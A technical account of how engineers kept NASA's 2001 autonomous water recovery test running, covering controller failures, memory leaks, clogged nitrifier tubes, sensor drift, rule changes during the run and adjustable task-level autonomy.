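A watchdog timer does not need to identify the cause of a failure, so it would have responded the same way to a corrupted packet, a programming error or a disconnected cable. But it did not prevent the bad packets or make the sequencer tolerate them, and Bonasso's team does not report fixing either problem.

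The watchdog timer would not have saved the bacteria in 2000, either, because it ran as part of the skill manager, on the same processor that the faulty power supply was resetting. The team would have needed a monitor on separate hardware with its own power to catch that failure. More recent NASA guidance on software errors recommends monitoring critical vehicle automation independently and responding once a person or a program detects a fault. The watchdog timers met this standard for failures of the sequencer but not for failures of the skill managers' own computers.

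The biological processor could remain safely in its safe state for only a limited time. Malin and colleagues report that about 95% of the water leaving the separator normally returned to the packed bed. The recycle pump probably kept running in the stand-alone arrangement, so water would have continued to flow past the bacteria. But they would have received no fresh waste to feed on, so someone had to restart the feed reasonably soon.

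According to Bonasso's team, the timers protected the plant from network failures for the rest of the test. At the reported rate, six or seven more faults would have occurred by 25 December. If each left the plant idle for as long as six hours, they would account for about 40 of the 84 hours of downtime, which is an estimated upper limit. The team accepted some lost production at night to protect the beds and membranes from damage.

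### Slow leaks in the software

All the software that the control team had written and installed in the water laboratory leaked memory, meaning that it took some of the computer's memory for a job and did not release it afterward. Even tiny leaks add up until the computer has no memory left and the program slows down or crashes. The engineers found leaks in the skill managers, the sequencer and the programs that exchanged messages with them.

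Ordinary testing was too short to expose the problem. Suppose a skill manager lost one kilobyte of memory each time it broadcast its readings, which it did every fifteen seconds. It would lose less than a megabyte in a four-hour test, which probably nobody would notice, but about 170 megabytes in a month, a large amount for a control computer of that time. The team had developed 3T for short robot runs, in which leaks of this size could have gone unnoticed for years.

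Bonasso's team recommends running such software for several days before delivery while measuring its memory use. The software would not crash in that time, but a steady rise in memory use would already be visible.

The team writes that leaks became noticeable only after weeks of operation, but does not say how many crashes or restarts they caused, so the number of resulting interventions is unclear. Leaks may have caused some of the sequencer's failures. If so, the watchdog timers would have protected the equipment from those failures too.

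### Power cuts and restarts

The water facility lost power five or six times during the test. Each time, all the pumps stopped and the valves stayed in their last positions. Losing power was less dangerous to the equipment than the message fault, because a stopped pump cannot force air into a membrane. The main danger was again to the bacteria.

By then the staff had learned to revive the bacterial colonies even after the longest likely gap, from just after the 11 p.m. check until people arrived at 4 or 5 a.m. In spring 2000 they had lost two weeks after a gap of about that length. Bonasso's team now considered a power failure a minor problem, although the software had not changed in this respect.

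Restarting the plant was the larger nuisance, both after power cuts and after the twenty-five or so hardware halts. At first the staff had to work out by hand what each subsystem had been doing when it stopped. Some of that was easy, since the motorized valves reported their positions. But the equipment's state did not show how long a subsystem had been in its current phase, and the software's record of the time disappeared when the computer lost power.

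The programmers therefore added a procedure that saved the internal state of the whole plant every thirty seconds. After an interruption, the sequencer read the last saved state and used it to determine how to continue. If the reverse-osmosis subsystem had stopped twenty minutes into its brine-concentrating phase, the sequencer would set the valves for that phase if they were not already in position, check that the right pumps were on, move the phase timer forward to twenty minutes and resume.

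The software's saved record of the phase was at most about thirty seconds out of date. Without it, the safest choice would probably have been to restart the phase or the whole cycle. A full cycle took about four and a half hours, so repeated restarts could have wasted a lot of processing time.

This was possible because the sequencer already checked each device before commanding it. Kortenkamp, Biswas and Manders explain in *Issues in Integrated Health Management of Life Support Systems* that each procedure also lists the conditions that should hold when it finishes. The sequencer could therefore restart a half-finished job without repeating every step.

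The saved state described the plant as it was before the interruption. If staff had replaced a pump or moved a valve in the meantime, the sequencer could detect the change only where it had a sensor. The person restarting the plant therefore still had to know what others had changed.

That person also had to be in the laboratory because, for security reasons, the team did not let anyone run the plant's procedures from outside. Control engineers could see from home that a subsystem had stopped, and several times they wanted to restart it from there, but someone had to go in.

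### Designing for a controller that will fail

After the test, members of the control team began to plan for controller failures. In *Requirements for an Autonomous Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support Systems*, Biswas, Bonasso and colleagues (2005) call for software that isolates a fault before it can cascade and cause catastrophic effects. They also want to be able to take down one or more subsystems without interrupting the rest of the control system. 3T was far from meeting these requirements, since the message fault had shown that one bad packet could bring down the skill managers for the entire plant.

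In the same year, *A Dynamically Reconfigurable Software Control Architecture for Advanced Life Support* (Bonasso and Martin, 2005) proposed a control system that engineers could rearrange while it ran, with as little equipment shutdown as possible. Bonasso and Martin predicted that it would dramatically reduce downtime from failed components.

*Distributed, Embedded Control for Life Support Development* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Kowing, 2007) describes a later redesign that removed both weak points. It replaced the large computer racks with small controllers built into the equipment and dropped the old message-passing arrangement. It also added spare controllers, so that if one controller failed, its control program could move automatically to another.

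A spare controller of this kind might have kept the bacteria alive in 2000 if it had run on a separate power supply. Engineers would still have had some reasons to intervene, because a spare controller cannot replace a worn pump or clear a clogged tube. The team used the new system to run a five-stage water distillation unit in an eighteen-month test at Johnson Space Center, and credited it with much less downtime than the old design.

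## Maintaining the water system: clogged tubes, worn parts and drifting sensors

The water plant needed regular maintenance even when its control software was working well. One of the most troublesome jobs was keeping the eight coiled tubes of the nitrifier, where bacteria converted the ammonia in the wastewater, from clogging. People did this job at first, then handed it to the software, and late in the test had to take back part of it.

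### How one clogged tube affected the others

The bacteria grew in a film on the inside walls of the tubes and needed a lot of oxygen. On Earth, a treatment plant can bubble air up through a tank, but bubbles do not rise in microgravity, so the designers sent air and water through the tubes together (Campbell, Vega and colleagues, 2003, *Development of a Gravity Independent Nitrification Biological Water Processor*).

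Morse, Jackson and colleagues (2002), in *Membrane Bioreactor for the Treatment of Simulated Wastewater*, describe tubes 200 feet long with a bore of an eighth of an inch, while Bonasso and colleagues put the length at 300 feet. A film half a millimeter thick all the way around would reduce the opening from about 3.2 millimeters to 2.2. When water flows smoothly without air, resistance is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the tube's diameter, so the pump would need about four and a half times the pressure to maintain the same flow. Air in the tube complicates the calculation, but the film clearly could cause trouble without filling the tube.

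A clog in one of the nitrifier's tubes increased the flow through the others. According to Malin and colleagues, each pump fed a pair of tubes. If one tube clogged completely and the pump kept delivering water at the same rate, the flow through the other could double, although a bypass around the nitrifier might take some of the excess. Faster flow raises the pressure and drags harder on the bacterial film, and Bonasso's team reports that it could shear healthy film off the walls. When this happened, the nitrifier lost bacteria from the open tubes as well as the capacity of the clogged one.

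The damage could also spread beyond the nitrifier. Bacteria in the packed bed got their oxygen from the nitrates and nitrites it produced. Any ammonia it failed to convert went on to the reverse-osmosis subsystem, and Morse and colleagues point out that removing this ammonia shortened the unit's life.

To prevent clogs, staff sloughed the tubes by raising the airflow through a tube to its maximum for several minutes, until the pressure dropped to a normal level. They aimed to thin the bacterial film without removing all of it, since the plant needed the bacteria.

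Schreckenghost and colleagues cite these clogs as an example of how living systems produce surprises, while Malin's team describes the buildup as a side effect of normal operation. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the clogs surprised the engineers at first but then kept coming back, so someone could schedule the work of clearing them.

### The "staff purge" flag

About halfway through the test, the engineers had to start purging individual tubes by hand. The purge often lowered the pressure enough to trigger an automatic shutdown in the biological processor. The software responded as its programmers intended, but the low pressure came from the maintenance, not a fault.

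Deleting the shutdown rule would have been risky. The nitrifier's pumps did not report their speed, so water pressure was the main evidence that they were running. Without the rule, the software would have done nothing if a pump had failed at night.

The programmers instead changed the shutdown procedure to check first for a "staff purge" flag, a marker in the sequencer's memory. If it found the flag, the procedure still issued the low-pressure warning but took no action. Staff set the flag by selecting "Purge By Staff" on the plant's main display, which also started a 20-minute timer. When the timer ran out, the software removed the flag and the shutdown worked again.

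The timer protected against someone forgetting to turn the low-pressure shutdown back on. Without it, a person could have purged a tube in the evening and gone home, leaving the processor without that protection until morning. The software would still have issued warnings, but nobody would have been in the laboratory to see them.

Some risk remained. If a person finished in five minutes and left, the shutdown would stay disabled for another fifteen. A pump could also fail during the purge, and the software would only issue a warning. That was less worrying because someone was working on the equipment at the time and might notice.

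If the work took more than 20 minutes, the shutdown could stop the equipment in the middle of a purge. At five minutes a tube, for example, staff could finish only four of the eight before the timer ran out. They could presumably set the flag again, but they had to remember to while working on the tubes.

An unwanted shutdown was probably better than leaving the shutdown rule off. It interrupted the work and might mean restarting some pumps, but the bacteria could survive for five or six hours without circulating water. If the rule had stayed off all night and a pump had failed, the team could have lost a bacterial colony.

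### From night visits to an hourly scheduler

As the film matured, the tubes needed sloughing more often. From February 2001 the software ran the plant overnight with nobody present, but staff eventually had to come in at night and on weekends to slough tubes. Several times they forgot or came late, and a tube clogged. Soon the tubes needed more sloughing than staff could do by hand.

The engineer responsible for the biological processor then asked the control team whether 3T's planner could help. The team wrote a scheduler that did the following once an hour:

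1. It compared the pressure in each tube with the maximum allowed for that tube.
2. It ranked the tubes by the difference between those pressures and by the time since each tube's last slough.
3. It started a new procedure that raised the airflow for a set period, much as staff had done by hand.

Staff could change the maximum for each tube on the screen, so they still decided how much buildup to tolerate.

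The pressures in the following example are invented. The published account does not explain how the scheduler combined pressure with waiting time, so the example assumes that only tubes above their maximum pressure qualify, that the tube furthest above its maximum goes first, and that ties go to the tube that has waited longer. The four tubes not listed are well below their maximums.

| Tube | Pressure (psi) | Maximum (psi) | Difference (psi) | Hours since last slough |
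|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 12.0 | +0.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 14.5 | 15.0 | −0.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 10.0 | +1.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 12.0 | +1.5 | 11 |

Tubes 5 and 7 are equally far above their maximum pressures, and tube 7 has waited longer, so the scheduler sloughs tube 7. Tube 3 has the highest pressure and the longest wait, but it is below its own maximum, so it does not qualify. An hour later, if the slough has worked and the other pressures have not changed, the scheduler sloughs tube 5, followed by tube 2 in the round after that.

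If the scheduler could treat only one tube in each round, it would fall behind whenever more than one tube an hour reached its limit. It seems to have come close to falling behind toward the end of the final test run, when it was sloughing a tube every hour, day and night. Each tube was being sloughed an average of three times a day.

While the procedure was new, the engineers wanted to watch it work, so the programmers had the sequencer send a notice of each slough. The notice appeared on the display and in the log, together with readings from the equipment, and also went by email to subscribers.

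Bonasso and colleagues call the scheduler their best AI success and treat the request for it as confirmation that the test needed AI. They also call the task a simple scheduling problem, which seems the better description, because sorting eight tubes once an hour takes very little planning. The software's main advantage over the staff was that it did this reliably every hour.

The team also believes that the biological processor could not have stayed viable through the second half of the test without the scheduler. This is plausible because manual sloughing had already fallen behind. A round-the-clock staff might have kept up for longer, but the water team had stopped working nights, partly because the software could by then run overnight without them.

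Eventually, air could not bring the pressure down in a few of the tubes. Staff had to clean the nitrifier's trap filter periodically and release pressure through hand-operated valves along the tubes, neither of which the software could do. The automatic slough may have contributed to the problem because it lasted for a set period, whereas staff had kept the air on until the pressure fell. This is probably not the full explanation, because if more air had been enough, staff could have lengthened the period instead of using the valves.

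Martin and colleagues later wrote that the automatic slough was only partially effective and that a person must eventually slough the nitrifier by hand. They made manual sloughing one of the first jobs covered by a later system for giving people permission to work on the plant.

Morse's team looked for a different reactor because the tubes needed a lot of maintenance and had a low rate of ammonia conversion. Texas Tech University had run a one-twentieth-scale copy of the plant for three years and had similar trouble, according to McLamore, Morse and colleagues (2004) in *Incorporation of a Membrane-Aerated Bioreactor in a Water Recovery System*. The team's replacement supplied air through a membrane, without bubbles, and was meant to reduce astronauts' maintenance time. It converted 55% to 61% of the ammonia, which met the minimum of 50%. The team also wanted it to last 365 days, but it had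 started running less than a year before the paper came out, in August 2003.

Bacterial film is still a problem in space. Muirhead, Hicks and colleagues (2025) list blockages among the operating difficulties of the space station's life-support systems, which use chemicals or radiation to inactivate microbes.

### Changing the evaporator's wick

The evaporator needed a new wick about every 45 days, which would have meant about six changes between March and December 2001. Engineers could tell a wick was spent when the electrical conductivity of the condensed water rose, because more dissolved salt was getting through. They then started a procedure to dry out the wick and replaced it by hand.

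For this job, staff used the plant's display to tell the software that the evaporator was unavailable. The reverse-osmosis subsystem kept running and sent its brine to an overflow tank. Once the evaporator was back in service, a pump returned the stored brine to its reservoir. If staff took the post-processor offline instead, its incoming water went back to the feed tank or down the drain, depending on what the test required.

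The person doing the work had to tell the software only one thing, and it adjusted the flow as needed. This was much better than an unexpected shutdown, which could gradually idle the whole plant. During a wick change, water that came through the reverse-osmosis membranes could still go to the post-processor, and only the brine had to be held for later. Replacing the membranes was more disruptive because it shut down the subsystem that supplied the other two.

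The setting did depend on staff to change it back, and there is no mention of a timer like the one for the staff purge. If someone had replaced the wick but forgotten to mark the evaporator as available, brine would presumably have kept flowing to the overflow tank until somebody noticed or the tank filled. A time limit would have been harder to choose here, though, because sending brine to an evaporator without a wick could have made matters worse.

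### Drifting sensors

The control computer received each sensor's signal as a number called a count. A linear equation in the skill manager converted the count into a pressure, flow rate or other quantity, and similar equations applied to variable outputs such as pump speeds. Over the months the instruments drifted, so the equations no longer gave the right values.

Suppose the equation multiplies the count by 0.01 (these figures are also invented). At a pressure of 12 psi, a new sensor sends a count of 1,200 and the software calculates 12. Months later, the same sensor sends 1,300 at the same pressure, and the software calculates 13. If an engineer tests the sensor at several known pressures and finds that it always reads 1 psi too high, the engineer only has to subtract 1 in the equation. If the error grows with the pressure, the engineer has to change the multiplier too.

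Such an error could have affected the slough scheduler. The team had planned to use one pressure sensor for all eight nitrifier tubes, so the same drift would have added 1 psi to every tube's reading. The order of the tubes would not have changed, but in the earlier example, tube 3 would have appeared half a psi above its maximum, and the software would have sloughed it too early. A sensor that read too low would have been more harmful, because the film could have built up past the limit staff had set.

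After each calibration, an engineer had to write the new equation into the skill manager's code and recompile it (translate it again into a form the computer can run). Bonasso's team presents the modular design as an advantage here because each subsystem had its own skill manager. The engineer had to interrupt only that subsystem, and only for the few seconds the new program took to reconnect to the message server.

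Martin and colleagues explain that the biological processor's pressure sensors, the main input for controlling it, needed calibration about every three months. Staff first had to disconnect the processor from the downstream subsystems and put it on standby. The modular software kept the restart short, but the calibration itself took longer, and the software could do little to reduce that time.

Engineers could change setpoints and warning limits while the plant was running, but the conversion equations were part of the compiled code, so correcting one or two numbers required someone who could edit and recompile the program. Storing those numbers in a separate file would probably have let engineers update them much as they updated a setpoint.

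The measuring and physical work would have remained. Biswas and colleagues write that calibration and changing filters were not easy to automate and still needed people.

### Slow devices and intermittent faults

Some equipment was slow even when new. The post-processor's oxygen concentrator, for example, took a minute and a half to come up to speed, and the evaporator's heaters took ten minutes or more to cool down.

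As the devices aged, some took several seconds longer to start and missed the sequencer's time limit, so the sequencer reported a failure even though the device still worked. For instance, if the concentrator originally needed 90 seconds to start and the procedure allowed 95, a delay of 6 seconds would have made the step fail every time. The engineers called this "activation drift" and became good at recognizing it.

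The obvious remedy was to allow more time, and Bonasso and colleagues mention new wait times among the adjustments that the controls needed. But with a longer limit, the software takes longer to detect a device that has failed. An engineer who keeps extending the limit may also stop noticing that a pump or concentrator starts more slowly every month, which probably means it is wearing out.

Over twelve months, pressure sensors, flow meters, a dew point sensor, the evaporator's blower and the main reverse-osmosis feed pump all deteriorated. The feed pump's failure was easy to notice because it stopped the test. The other equipment deteriorated gradually, and its symptoms often came and went.

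At first, neither the water team nor the control engineers could reliably tell whether such a problem came from the hardware or the software. A low flow reading, for example, could result from a worn pump, a partly blocked pipe, a drifting flow meter, an outdated conversion equation or a command that never reached the pump. An activation failure was especially confusing because the hardware had become slower and the software's time limit was now too short for it.

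The engineers had already run a biological processor for at least a year, but that didn't show them how the other three subsystems would age. They also had few tools for capturing brief faults. For each one, they had to add code that recorded what the programs were doing, wait for the fault to recur and then study the results, which took a lot of time.

After about six months, the engineers knew each subsystem well enough to find the causes of problems more easily. Crews may have difficulty gaining that familiarity on a space mission. Bonasso's team expected that future crews would have many more systems to look after and would not watch them closely enough to learn what normal readings looked like.

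The team suggested using machine learning to track the gradual changes. A later project used the plant's logs to model its behavior, so that software could detect departures from normal operation. A model built from records of equipment that is already worn may classify the wear as normal.

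## Changed test goals and control rules rewritten during the run

Engineers sometimes intervened in the water recovery test even though the equipment worked and the software followed its rules, because the water team's goals had changed. Schreckenghost and colleagues list changes in operations and software errors as separate reasons for revising control software over a long run.

A rule that sends water to a certain tank has an outdated goal if the team now wants the water somewhere else. It has a missing case if it doesn't cover what to do when the tank is full, and a programming error if the programmer meant to open one valve but typed the name of another.

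An engineer can find the mistyped valve by comparing the program with its specification. The engineer won't find the full tank this way if the specification omits it too, and the outdated goal may go unnoticed until someone asks the team what it wants.

### Five ways of running the plant

The water team planned a series of runs called test points, each with its own configuration. Bonasso and colleagues list five. The five differed in the amount of wastewater, the hours of operation and the destination of the condensate (the water that the evaporator recovered from brine).

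| Wastewater load | Hours a day | Where the condensate went | Relative processing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 24 | Post-processor | 1 |
| Two people | 24 | Feed tank | 1 |
| Four people | 24 | Feed tank | 2 |
| Two people | 18 | Post-processor | 1.33 |
| Two people | 18 | Feed tank | 1.33 |

The rates in the last column are estimates based on the assumptions that each person produced the same amount of wastewater and that the plant treated a full day's supply within its operating hours. They exclude recycled water. The 18-hour schedule allowed six hours a day for maintenance.

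Returning the condensate to the feed tank reduced the load on the ion exchange beds in the post-processor but increased it on the earlier subsystems. If 15% of the water became brine and the evaporator recovered all of it, the biological processor would have had to treat about 118 liters for every 100 liters of new wastewater. In the four-person and 18-hour configurations, the reverse-osmosis subsystem also returned some of its cleaned water to the feed tank during the saltiest parts of its cycle.

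Unlike a new setpoint, a change in where the water went, and under what conditions, could require a new rule.

### Filters that lasted too long

Each test point was to last until the plant could no longer produce drinkable water, which the team defined as when organic carbon in the water leaving the last of three ion exchange beds rose above a set limit. The team expected each test point to take 30 to 40 days, so all five would have taken about five to seven months.

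Soon after the test began in January 2001, the team realized that a single test point might take three months, and all five might take fifteen. Long-lasting beds suited a project that aimed to use fewer supplies, but they made the test too long. The team cut the beds to a third of their size and restarted the first test point in March, losing about two months of progress.

If a bed's life is proportional to its size, the smaller beds should have lasted about a month. But the five test points took until 25 December, an average of roughly 56 days each, possibly because three of the five configurations kept the condensate away from the beds.

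When the beds wore out, the software treated this as a problem with the water and sent the water back to the feed tank. That was the right response, but for the water team the worn-out beds also marked the planned end of a test point, and someone had to decide what to run next. After the last test point, the team returned the plant to its first configuration for the antibiotic study.

### Cleaning the membranes twice as often

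At the start of the test, the software sloughed the reverse-osmosis membranes after every eight cycles, or about once every 36 hours. Engineers later noticed that the quality of the cleaned water tended to drop toward the end of the last two cycles before each slough.

The engineers tried shorter intervals and settled on four cycles, or about 18 hours. The trials took more than a week and a half because each one had to run for days to show an effect. An eight-cycle interval lasts 36 hours, so only seven fit in a week and a half.

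The count of eight no longer suited the membranes. The software counted correctly, so this was not a programming error, and the team's goal of getting clean water from the membranes had not changed.

The interval of four was not permanent either, because a new membrane, or a test point that recycled a different amount of water, could require a new one as often as every month. If each search had taken as long as the first, the engineers would have spent about a third of their time experimenting. The slough detector saved time in these searches. The reverse-osmosis engineer had to compare water quality with the number of sloughs, and without the detector she would have had to count them in days of the sequencer's tracking logs.

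Doubling the frequency added at most four minutes of cleaning every 36 hours. The team presumably had some other reason not to slough after every cycle, such as wear on the membranes.

### The condensate pump

Under the original rule, the evaporator's condensate pump sent condensate to the post-processor whenever the reverse-osmosis subsystem was not sending water there, for example during a purge. This kept the post-processor running for as long as possible.

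Over the course of the test, the programmers added three conditions:

- If the condensate tank was full, the pump sent water to the post-processor to prevent an overflow.
- If the water leaving the post-processor was too conductive, a sign of dissolved salts, the pump stopped sending condensate.
- If the test point called for returning condensate to the feed tank, the software used a different pumping scheme.

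The first two conditions covered cases the original rule had missed. That rule let the tank keep filling while the reverse-osmosis subsystem supplied the post-processor, and let the pump keep adding water when the post-processor was already failing to clean it. The third condition reflected a new goal. Sending condensate to the post-processor during a purge was correct in the first test point but wrong in the second, even though the equipment and its readings could have been the same in both.

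The conditions could also conflict. A full tank required pumping and high conductivity required stopping, so the programmers had to decide what to do when both occurred. Together with the original condition, whether the reverse-osmosis subsystem was supplying water, there were now four yes-or-no conditions and sixteen possible combinations. Many could share the same response, but integrating the evaporator with the rest of the plant still meant rewriting the two methods it had needed when it ran alone and adding five more.

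### Averaging the organic carbon

The post-processor's target was less than half a milligram of organic carbon per liter, compared with 1.5 milligrams in typical household tap water. Its skill manager calculated a running average using readings from an analyzer that measured the carbon in the water and a scale that weighed the water in the product tank.

Whenever a high reading made the software divert water to the feed tank, the product tank stopped filling, so the scale showed no new water and the average stopped changing. This hardly mattered early in the test, when the high readings were brief. As the evaporator's wicks and the reverse-osmosis membranes deteriorated, the high readings lasted longer and occurred more often, and the average became less accurate.

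This example uses invented figures and assumes a simple average weighted by volume and a fixed limit of 0.5 milligrams per liter. Suppose the product tank has received 100 liters of water containing 0.3 milligrams per liter. The plant then produces 30 liters at 1.3 milligrams per liter, and the software diverts them.

- The original calculation ignores the diverted water, so the average stays at 0.3.
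- Including the diverted water gives (100 × 0.3 + 30 × 1.3) ÷ 130, or about 0.53, which is over the limit.
- If the next water contains 0.2 milligrams per liter, the plant must produce a little over 13 liters of it before the average falls back to 0.5.

To include the diverted water, the software needed its volume, which it could calculate from the flow rates in the reverse-osmosis and evaporation subsystems. The post-processor's skill manager could not read the reverse-osmosis flow data, which was on a different computer rack, but the sequencer had access to all the readings it needed.

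The programmers therefore wrote a new procedure for the sequencer, which took over the calculation whenever the plant was diverting water. Once the average fell below the allowed level, the sequencer sent the water back to the product tank and gave the skill manager the updated figures to continue from.

This was probably not the only solution, though Bonasso's team calls it the obvious one. The message server could in principle pass data between any two parts of the system, so the programmers might have been able to supply the flow rates to the skill manager. That would have meant changing and recompiling its code, whereas they could add a procedure to the sequencer without interrupting anything.

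The original calculation was correct only while water was entering the tank or during short interruptions. The new average covered all the water the plant had produced, including water that never reached the product tank. This made it a better measure of the plant's performance, but not of the water someone would drink.

### Changing procedures on a running plant

When a task required a procedure, the sequencer made a working copy from its library. A programmer changed a rule by storing a new version in the library, and the sequencer used it the next time it needed that procedure. A purge already under way would presumably have finished under the old version.

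The programmers could change the main display in the same way. In the early months, the test engineers often asked for information the original design had left out, such as the time elapsed in the current reverse-osmosis phase. A control engineer could add it without disturbing the control code.

After the first month, the team put the control code under configuration control, so programmers had to discuss each change with the water team at a weekly meeting before making it. Staff stopped working nights at about the same time, which left fewer people around to notice a mistake.

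A weekly meeting could delay a change by up to seven days. That was probably acceptable for most rules, because the plant often took days to show whether a change had worked. Bonasso's team reports that the water team appreciated how quickly the programmers made approved changes.

Live replacement probably saved only a modest amount of downtime, especially once the sequencer could resume from a saved state. It was more useful for letting engineers keep adjusting the rules as they learned how the plant behaved. It also let the programmers later add automatic sloughing of the nitrifier tubes.

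A faulty procedure could run all night with nobody in the laboratory. The watchdog timers would not have detected it, because a sequencer can communicate normally while following a bad rule. The automatic shutdowns gave some protection, as long as the change had not affected them.

*Using Discourse to Modify Control Procedures* (Bonasso, 2002) describes a temporary fix for the shutdowns that staff triggered when they purged nitrifier tubes by hand. The programmers disabled the lines of code that stopped the pumps, left the warning in place, and restored the lines after the maintenance. The plant's protection therefore depended on a programmer remembering to put the code back. The programmers probably used this fix before they added the "staff purge" flag and its 20-minute timer.

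### Testing changes on simulated hardware

The programmers tested new procedures in their own laboratory before installing them in the water plant. They used "virtual skills," which replaced the skill manager and connected the procedure to a simple simulation of the equipment. These tests could show that a procedure turned the right valves in the right order. They were less likely to show how a worn membrane would respond, because the programmers had originally based the simulations on the hardware they expected, before the real equipment was available.

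Malin's team ran a more detailed simulation for the 1997 gas transfer software, which showed what ordinary testing could miss. *Using Hybrid Modeling for Testing Intelligent Software for Lunar-Mars Closed Life Support* (Malin, 1999) describes running the sequencer against simulated chambers at about twenty times normal speed. The developers had already tested the software's parts separately and with the hardware.

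The software was supposed to switch to the building's carbon dioxide supply when the tank of gas collected from the crew ran low. It did so except when carbon dioxide in the wheat chamber was between two warning levels. In that range, the following happened:

1. The software stopped the normal flow of carbon dioxide and handed control to a local controller in the wheat chamber.
2. The local controller started a backup injection system.
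3. The backup system drew from the depleted tank, because the software had not switched the supply.
4. Carbon dioxide in the wheat chamber continued to fall.

Handing over to the local controller was reasonable if the supply was full, but the developers seem not to have considered a low chamber and a low tank together. The fault may instead have been a coding error, if the specification did cover that combination. Malin notes that software problems more often come from mistaken requirements or a poor understanding of the system than from coding errors.

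Malin and colleagues later simulated the biological processor using the water plant's control software with only some user-interface code removed. This avoided the risk of testing a version that behaved differently from the one in the plant. But the simulation did not cover the membranes, the evaporator or the post-processor in detail, so it could not have fully tested any of the three rule changes. The team had not yet used it to test the new procedures for clogged nitrifier tubes, and it did not represent the bacteria's sensitivity to their surroundings.

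Even a perfect simulation would not have shown that the team now wanted the condensate in the feed tank. The weekly meetings were better suited to catching outdated goals because the people who set the goals attended.

Bonasso later built a tool that let engineers change procedures themselves through a typed conversation while the plant was running. The tool edited a copy of the procedure, displayed the new steps and asked whether the user was satisfied. In a sample session, the user deleted the step that stopped a nitrifier pump at low pressure, then changed her mind, and the tool restored the original steps. If she had accepted the change, the sequencer would have used it from its next cycle.

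The confirmation reduced the chance that the tool would misinterpret a request, but it did not test whether the new procedure was safe. The tool also had no equivalent of the 20-minute timer, so the user had to ask for the original procedure back after the maintenance. Bonasso had only demonstrated the tool on a laptop and had not yet run user trials. People who saw the demonstrations found the structure of the procedures harder to learn than the conversation. This is a concern because users would need to understand a procedure to recognize a dangerous change.

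## Setting autonomy task by task instead of switching the software off

Rewriting a procedure changes what the software does from then on, but in many interventions a person only wanted to do one job for a few minutes or hours while the software carried on with everything else. A single on/off switch does not allow that. The builders of 3T had been working on ways to adjust autonomy since late 1995, and their 1997 gas transfer software already had task-level autonomy, in which each task or procedure has its own setting, so one can be manual while the rest stay automatic.

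### What a level of autonomy can mean

In Dorais and colleagues' broad definition of adjustable autonomy, a running system has many possible levels of autonomy, and a person, another system or the system itself can change the level. The aim was to let people step in as much as possible while minimizing the need for them to do so.

The level can refer to any of four things. Dorais and colleagues explain them with a Mars rover, but each has a counterpart in the water plant:

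- How complex the commands are. A rover that receives an order to find layers in a rock has to work out far more for itself than one that receives an order to drive ten meters. In the water plant, ordering a complete purge left more to the software than ordering one valve to turn.
- How many subsystems the software controls. A rover can steer itself while a scientist operates its camera, and the water software could run three subsystems while staff worked on the fourth.
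- When the software overrides manual control. A rover might block a command that would damage it. The water software shut down the biological processor at low pressure even if a person had caused the drop.
- How long the software runs by itself. A year alone demands more of a rover than a day does. The water plant usually ran for about six hours between an engineer's checks.

These can change separately, so calling a plant "more" or "less" autonomous can be misleading. For example, while staff purged a nitrifier tube by hand, the software still controlled all four subsystems and accepted complex commands. Only the override changed. For 20 minutes, the software would not stop the processor at low pressure.

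### Why a single switch fails

Many systems make the user choose between running everything automatically and running everything manually. Dorais and colleagues also describe the control software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which had two options in between. Ground controllers could send conditional instructions and let the software recover from faults along the way, or they could insert their own commands while the software followed its plan.

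In spring 2000, the water team took both running subsystems "off controls," which was close to using a single off switch. This made sense because the computer rack was failing. For routine maintenance, though, switching everything off would have caused three problems.

One problem with switching the software off is that it stops the monitoring. In the gas transfer test, the sequencer detected warning conditions as well as choosing actions, so switching it off would have stopped those warnings just as people began changing the equipment. Someone replacing a filter would have had to monitor the rest of the plant too, or leave it unmonitored.

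The software also loses track of what people have changed. Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe this problem in *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, for a robot arm that shared a maintenance job with a person. In their extreme case, the person forgets to secure a fastener that the robot's next action depends on. More often, the person puts a tool back at a slightly different angle. In a life-support plant, the equivalent might be a valve someone left half open.

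Both problems make it harder to return to automatic control. The longer the software has been off, the more has probably changed, and someone has to find out what changed before turning it back on. The water staff had a similar problem after early power cuts and hardware halts, when they had to work out by hand what each subsystem had been doing.

Even when operators can set autonomy task by task, they still need a way to switch the software off completely. In the gas transfer test, manual commands passed through the control software, so they worked only if the skill manager and the computer were working. When the rack failed in 2000, setting a task to manual would not have helped, and the team needed a way to bypass the software entirely.

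### Choosing who does each step

In the gas transfer software, Schreckenghost explains, each task had a manual or automatic setting. The robot project extended this to each basic action of an arm that maintained a mock experiment bay by changing a battery, tightening bolts and holding up crystals for an expert to inspect. By default, the software prompted the user each time to choose whether the robot or the person should do the action. The user could also take over everything by remote control, or let the robot finish all the remaining work.

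A user could set the autonomy of a whole procedure at once instead of setting each action separately. Assigning the procedure to a person made its basic actions manual, while assigning it to the robot made them automatic, and the user could change the assignment partway through. The software offered no choice for work that only one of them could do. For instance, the arm was not dexterous enough to remove the bay's shielding blanket, so that job always went to a person.

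Requiring a person's approval for every action may be reasonable for a short job with someone watching, but it would be a nuisance in a plant that runs for months. The reverse-osmosis subsystem purged itself about every four and a half hours, in five steps. If each step had required approval, the purges alone would have produced about 27 requests a day, some of them at night. A life-support plant needs to run automatically by default, with a person choosing the exceptions.

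A drawback of separate settings is the number of combinations. Four subsystems that can each be manual or automatic have 16, compared with two for a single switch. Engineers cannot easily test all of them, and the person arriving for the next shift has to know which one is in use.

### Commands and suspensions of different sizes

Schreckenghost and colleagues report that suspensions ranged from a single procedure to all automatic commands for a subsystem. The commands available to people covered a similar range. The table below gives examples from both tests.

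| Level | What a person could command | What a person could suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Turn a valve, start a pump, switch a relay | Use of one sensor during calibration |
| Procedure | Purge the reverse-osmosis subsystem | The low-pressure shutdown during a manual tube purge |
| Subsystem | Run the biological processor in its stand-alone mode | All automatic commands to that subsystem |

The water team needed these commands most during construction, functional testing and the first three months of 2001. According to Bonasso and colleagues, the programmers gave the team the same interfaces they used to test their own code. This took little extra work, and it meant that a manual valve command ran one of the sequencer's basic procedures with the same checks as in automatic operation, whereas turning a valve with a wrench bypassed those checks.

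In the gas transfer test, users could activate the skill for a single piece of hardware. This helped them try a new way of directing the gas, because they chose the order of the actions while the skill manager still handled the electrical signals.

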